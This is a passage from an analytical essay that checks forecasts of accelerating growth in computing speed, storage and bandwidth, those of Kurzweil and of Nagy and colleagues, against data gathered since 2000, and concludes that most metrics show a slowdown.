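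Tuomi had not said that. Muehlhauser and Rieber explain that he was using "exponential" in the strict sense, while Kurzweil was using it very loosely. Kurzweil's two computers show that computing per dollar improved several million-fold, which nobody disputed. But two points give only an average rate of growth. An exponential, a hyperbola or a series of irregular jumps could pass through both.

Nagy and colleagues agree with Kurzweil on the main historical question, that progress in information technology sped up over the long run, but they give little support to his particular curve, the double exponential. It did slightly worse than the power curve in most of the series, though they thought it might still predict best. They studied only storage, bandwidth and computation, so their result is no evidence for acceleration in brain scanning or biotechnology.

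They also did not expect the trends to continue indefinitely. They mentioned possible physical limits on computation and quoted Jurvetson's remark that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that rate, a factory would cost about a thousand times as much after thirty years.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, and that Kurzweil's trends have room for only about ten times the growth already achieved. That estimate depends on treating the whole trend as one S-curve rather than as a succession of devices, each with its own S-curve.

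### Does the curve point to a technological singularity?

In their journal article, Nagy and colleagues distinguished the mathematical singularity from the technological one. Nagy and two of these colleagues were bolder in an extended abstract from the same year. They argued that anyone debating a technological singularity should take finite-time singularities seriously, and that writers on the subject had neglected them. They quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that technology was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and guessed that he might have meant a hyperbola.

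Kurzweil was among the writers Nagy and colleagues criticised. In an appendix to his 2005 book, he derived equations with hyperbolic solutions but rejected them because infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Nagy's team thought this missed the point, because they expected the hyperbola to end in something like a phase transition in physics, such as water turning to steam.

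The two sides are closer than this suggests. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) says that his "singularity" refers to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity. Nagy and colleagues likewise connected their phase transition with a "prediction wall", a time beyond which nobody can foresee events.

However, a fitted hyperbola does not show what happens after the change. Progress might slow down, as population growth did in their own example, or something new might take over. The case for a technological singularity would need a separate argument about what machines could do with the extra storage, bandwidth and computation, which none of the six series measures.

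## Have computation, storage and bandwidth kept accelerating?

If growth stayed superexponential after the 2011 study's data ended, doubling times since then should be shorter than those fitted for 2000 and still shrinking. In the earlier hypothetical example, the doubling time would have fallen from two years in 2000 to about ten weeks by the start of 2026.

Of the accelerating curves that Nagy and colleagues compared, the power curve and the double exponential predict that doubling times have shortened since 2000, while the piecewise exponential predicts that they have stayed the same, unless there has been another break. If doubling times have become longer, all three have failed as forecasts.

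The benchmarks here are independent estimates of growth in the years around 2000 rather than the study's fitted values. They can show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, but not how far off any one fitted curve has been.

### Raw computing speed

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. As Muehlhauser and Rieber pointed out in 2014, Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to project clock speeds up to 2016, and actual speeds fell well short. But this isn't direct evidence against the 2011 study, which measured instructions per second, not cycles. Chipmakers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip. Eight processors can carry out up to eight times as many instructions per second as one, if the work can be split into pieces that run simultaneously.

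Supercomputers take this approach furthest. The TOP500 list has ranked them since 1993 by the number of floating-point operations (flops) they perform per second on a standard problem in 64-bit arithmetic. From 1993 to 2018, the theoretical peak speed of the fastest machine doubled about every 14 months. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) reported much the same pace for 2007–2016, 82% a year. The record in 2016 was 93 petaflops (93 million billion operations per second). He expected supercomputers to reach an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, by 2017, but at 82% a year they would have taken until about 2020.

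Growth since then has been much slower. The Chinese machine LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is about 24 times the 2016 record, so the record doubled every 2.2 years on average over the decade. Had the record grown 82% a year, it would have reached about 37 exaflops. The November list brought no new record. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history.

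Part of the slowdown may come from a shift in spending. The combined speed of all 500 systems grew only 4.4% in six months, according to a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), which also cites the organisers' view that new hardware is increasingly going into large AI clusters. If the owners of those clusters don't submit them to the list, it could be missing the world's fastest computers.

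Data on individual chips don't depend on which supercomputers are entered in the list. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found nearly the same doubling time as the supercomputer records give for 2016–2026. So the AI clusters missing from the list probably don't explain the whole slowdown, though those clusters could include faster machines simply because their owners bought more chips.

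### Why AI chip speeds don't extend the old series

The speeds that chipmakers advertise for AI look much more impressive, but they are for calculations with less precise numbers. A computer can store a number in 64 bits, or less precisely in 32, 16 or 8. Shorter formats need less memory and computation, and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes that AI developers have moved towards them over time, using hardware designed for them.

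The supercomputer El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflops on the standard 64-bit test and 16.7 on a test that allows mixed precision, about nine times as much. A record series that switched from the first test to the second would gain more than three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the recent pace, without anyone building a new machine. The ranking would change too, since TOP500 lists LineShine first on the 64-bit test and fourth on the mixed-precision one.

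MIPS, the unit in Koh and Magee's series, measures general-purpose instructions. Much of an AI chip's advertised speed comes from circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. Joining these speeds to a MIPS series would make the move to specialised circuits and shorter number formats look like acceleration in general computing.

Epoch AI, a research group, partly corrects for precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that can do either 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score either way. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, which avoids the problem but understates what the chips can do for AI. Neither measure is equivalent to MIPS.

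Growth in the computing power used to train AI models can't settle the question either, because developers can use more by buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, quarterly spending on the AI chips it tracks rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, after inflation, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Buyers therefore got about 40 times as much computing power each quarter, and higher spending accounts for three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

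### Computing power per dollar

In an early check on the trend in price-performance, Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially. They relied on their extension of Koh and Magee's series because they couldn't find the sources behind Kurzweil's own chart, which ran to 2010. This is only mild evidence against acceleration, because the extension added too few years for a slight acceleration to stand out. Refitting the curves to the extended series would be useful, but AI Impacts reports that the links to the dataset appear to be broken.

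They also warned that the trend might not last, partly because of "dark silicon", the growing share of a chip that has to stay switched off to keep it from overheating. In *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management*, Butler, Mount and Hildreth (2013) charted what particle physics experiments had actually got for their money. Processing power per dollar had doubled every 1.3 years on average over three decades, but the data were consistent with a marked slowdown from about 2010.

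Nordhaus extended his series to 2014 and reported that the cost of computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940. That would have cut the cost by 24 powers of ten, but the vertical scale of his chart covers only 16. The figure makes more sense as a 53% annual gain in computing per dollar, which means a doubling time of about 1.6 years. Nordhaus thought that chip speeds might have slowed in the final decade, but that parallel computing and better software had made up for it in many applications, though better software doesn't raise MIPS per dollar.

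Graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, have since become the main hardware for training AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that flops per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs typically used in machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs.

Epoch's latest figures, which adjust for precision, show somewhat faster progress. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the acceleration in the last six quarters came from this one new generation of chips.

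A longer comparison gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which entered the sales data in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's P100 from 2016, so performance per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years.

This is also very close to the 50% a year Magee reported for 1965–2005, so on that comparison progress has been steady. It is slower than the progress in 1995–2006, for which Nordhaus's earlier data imply a doubling time of 1.1 years. Neither comparison shows acceleration. Jurvetson's pure exponential, which he defends again in *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), describes the recent data better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

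A series of records would look different from Epoch AI's average. Google's TPU v6e has offered the most performance per dollar since late 2024, and no chip in the data had beaten it by the end of 2025. The record would have stood still for more than a year while the average more than doubled. But Google holds the record partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin.

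### The forecast of a thousandfold improvement

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a forecast from Kurzweil's double exponential. It added one recent graphics card, the $270 AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar and fitted a curve by eye. The curve's doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and still shrinking.

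The author argued that studies finding doubling times of two to three years had looked at only one technology, the GPU, as its S-curve flattened. An ordinary exponential would make computing about ten times cheaper by 2030, while the superexponential curve implied a roughly 1,000-fold improvement in seven years.

The 1,000-fold figure seems too high even for the curve. Seven years at a constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give about a 180-fold improvement. To reach 1,000-fold, the doubling time would have to average 0.70 years, a much sharper fall than Kurzweil's century-long trend suggests. Someone replied asking how the curve could produce 1,000. The author said the figure was a rough reading of the chart, but still expected at least a 100-fold improvement.

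Other replies mentioned physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author responded that price-performance can improve without faster chips, because mass production can make the same chip cheaper. Another commenter pointed to reports that Nvidia kept 80–90% of the price of its AI chips as profit, so competition alone might cut prices by a factor of ten. That could well happen, but only once, because it would use up most of the profit margin.

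The most damaging reply came from a former chip designer, who used a list of machines on Wikipedia to work out how long each hundredfold gain in performance per dollar had taken. The gain ending in 2003 took six years, the one ending in 2012 took nine, and the one ending with the designer's own AMD card took eleven. The doubling times were therefore 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. There are only four data points, but they show the doubling time getting longer, while superexponential growth requires it to get shorter.

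The post's table was also inconsistent about numerical precision. It listed Nvidia's H100 at the 8-bit speed of its specialised units, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 at its general-purpose speed. One reply said the 4090's specialised units were at least eight times as fast as the figure in the table.

So far, progress is well short of the forecast. Epoch's average rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, almost exactly the pace of a tenfold gain over seven years. Steady progress towards a 1,000-fold gain would have required a rise of about 15-fold. Even Google's TPU v6e, at its favourable price, offers only about six times the average performance per dollar of early 2023. For the forecast to come true by this measure, Epoch's average would have to double about every seven months from 2026 to the end of 2030.

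### Storage

Koh and Magee tracked the best storage device of any kind, so their series could keep rising even if disks stopped improving. By 2013, Butler and colleagues found that the bits on four-terabyte disks were already close to the smallest area that could hold its magnetism reliably. Tape was still very far from its physical limits.

Flash memory, which stores data in chips, was meanwhile replacing disks in laptops and other consumer devices. Flash isn't subject to the limits of magnetic storage, so a data series limited to the densest devices could have continued with flash. The trouble with disks therefore doesn't prove that storage density as a whole has slowed.

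Muehlhauser and Rieber's figures for another kind of memory chip, DRAM, do show a slowdown. DRAM is a computer's working memory and loses its contents without power, so it wasn't among Koh and Magee's storage devices. For twenty years, the capacity of new DRAM chips quadrupled every three years, doubling every 18 months. After 1998 it doubled every two years, and the doubling from 2006 to 2010 took four.

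The evidence is clearer for storage per dollar. Disk capacity per dollar grew exponentially for about thirty years, at a rate close to that of processing power in the physicists' purchases. Then, in October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several hard drive factories and prices rose. Prices were still comparatively flat in 2014, when Muehlhauser and Rieber tentatively attributed the slowdown to the floods. Butler and colleagues thought exponential growth was "almost certainly over" because of two more fundamental problems, the magnetic limit and a shrinking consumer market.

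Later prices support the physicists' view. Rik Blok collected component prices from Canadian shop advertisements every month, and his *Trends in Computing (2011)* includes data up to January 2021. By then, more than nine years after the floods, disk capacity per dollar was falling at a rate that would halve it in about seven years. Working memory per dollar was doubling only every 53 months.

These figures can change quickly because Blok's method gives most weight to roughly the last 18 months. His estimate for memory was also 53 months in October 1995, just before prices collapsed and progress sped up sharply. A slow estimate in 2021 doesn't rule out a similar recovery, but the disk figures are hard to explain as a temporary effect of a flood in 2011.

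Butler and colleagues thought tape technology could double capacity per dollar every 18 months. But they expected the doubling to take about three years in products on sale, because only about two major companies made the drives and neither saw much reason to compete.

A record series would hide most of these price rises. Suppose a dollar buys 20 gigabytes in 2011, 14 in 2012, 18 in 2013 and 22 in 2014. The series includes only the records, 20 and 22, so the price rise appears as a three-year gap. A curve fitted in 2013 would use data ending in 2011, so it would not reflect the price rise. The memory shortage of 2026, caused by demand from AI data centres, could leave a similar gap, lasting until prices fall below their previous low. A curve fitted before then would not reflect the shortage either.

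### Bandwidth

Around 2000, people who followed networks thought bandwidth was growing even faster than computing. In 1999, Gray recalled in *What Next?* a 1995 prediction that deployed bandwidth would triple every year, and said that actual growth seemed to be even faster. But deployed bandwidth counts every cable in use, so it rises whenever companies lay more of them, while Koh and Magee measured the speed of a single line.

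Butter's law, which *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* lists for a single optical fibre, is closer to their metric, but its nine-month doubling time can't have lasted. From 2000 to 2026 it would have multiplied a fibre's capacity by about 27 billion. Even a fibre that carried only one gigabit per second in 2000 would now have to carry more than 100,000 bits for each oscillation of its infrared light, far more than is physically plausible.

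The capacity of undersea cables could keep rising after growth in capacity per fibre had slowed, because engineers can put more fibres in a cable as well as send more data through each one. But adding fibres, like adding processors to a supercomputer, raises the total without improving the individual parts.

Cost per unit of capacity and distance is even harder to track, because the price of a connection depends on much more than technology. Butler and colleagues tracked what particle physicists paid for long-haul links and found a major break in the trend when governments deregulated telecommunications and European telephone monopolies ended. An analyst who fitted an accelerating curve through that break would mistake the effect of a change in the law for an improvement in engineering.

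Blok also tracked home internet connections and estimated in 2021 that speed per dollar of monthly fee was doubling every 56 months, give or take 14. That is slow, but these figures can't extend Koh and Magee's series, which accounts for distance, because a household's bill doesn't depend on how far its data travels.

### The six metrics compared

None of the six metrics shows a clear speed-up since 2000, and four show signs of a slowdown, though the evidence for bandwidth applies only to individual fibres.

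| Metric | Doubling time around 2000 (independent estimate) | Doubling time since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per cubic centimetre | 1 year (Kryder's law, disks only) | Disks near their magnetic limit by 2013; flash may have continued the trend | Not comparable |
| Storage per dollar | About 1.3 years (disks, three decades to 2013) | No doubling in the latest data: disk capacity per dollar was falling in January 2021 | Slower |
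| Bandwidth | 9 months (Butter's law, per fibre) | Necessarily longer than 9 months per fibre | Slower per fibre |
| Bandwidth per kilometre per dollar | No steady rate, because of deregulation | 4.7 years for home connections, as of January 2021 | Not comparable |
| Computing speed | 1.2 years (fastest supercomputer, 1993–2018) | 2.2 years (fastest supercomputer, 2016–2026) | Slower |
| Computing speed per dollar | 1.1 years (1995–2006) | 1.7 years (AI chips, 2023–2025, adjusted for precision) | Slower |
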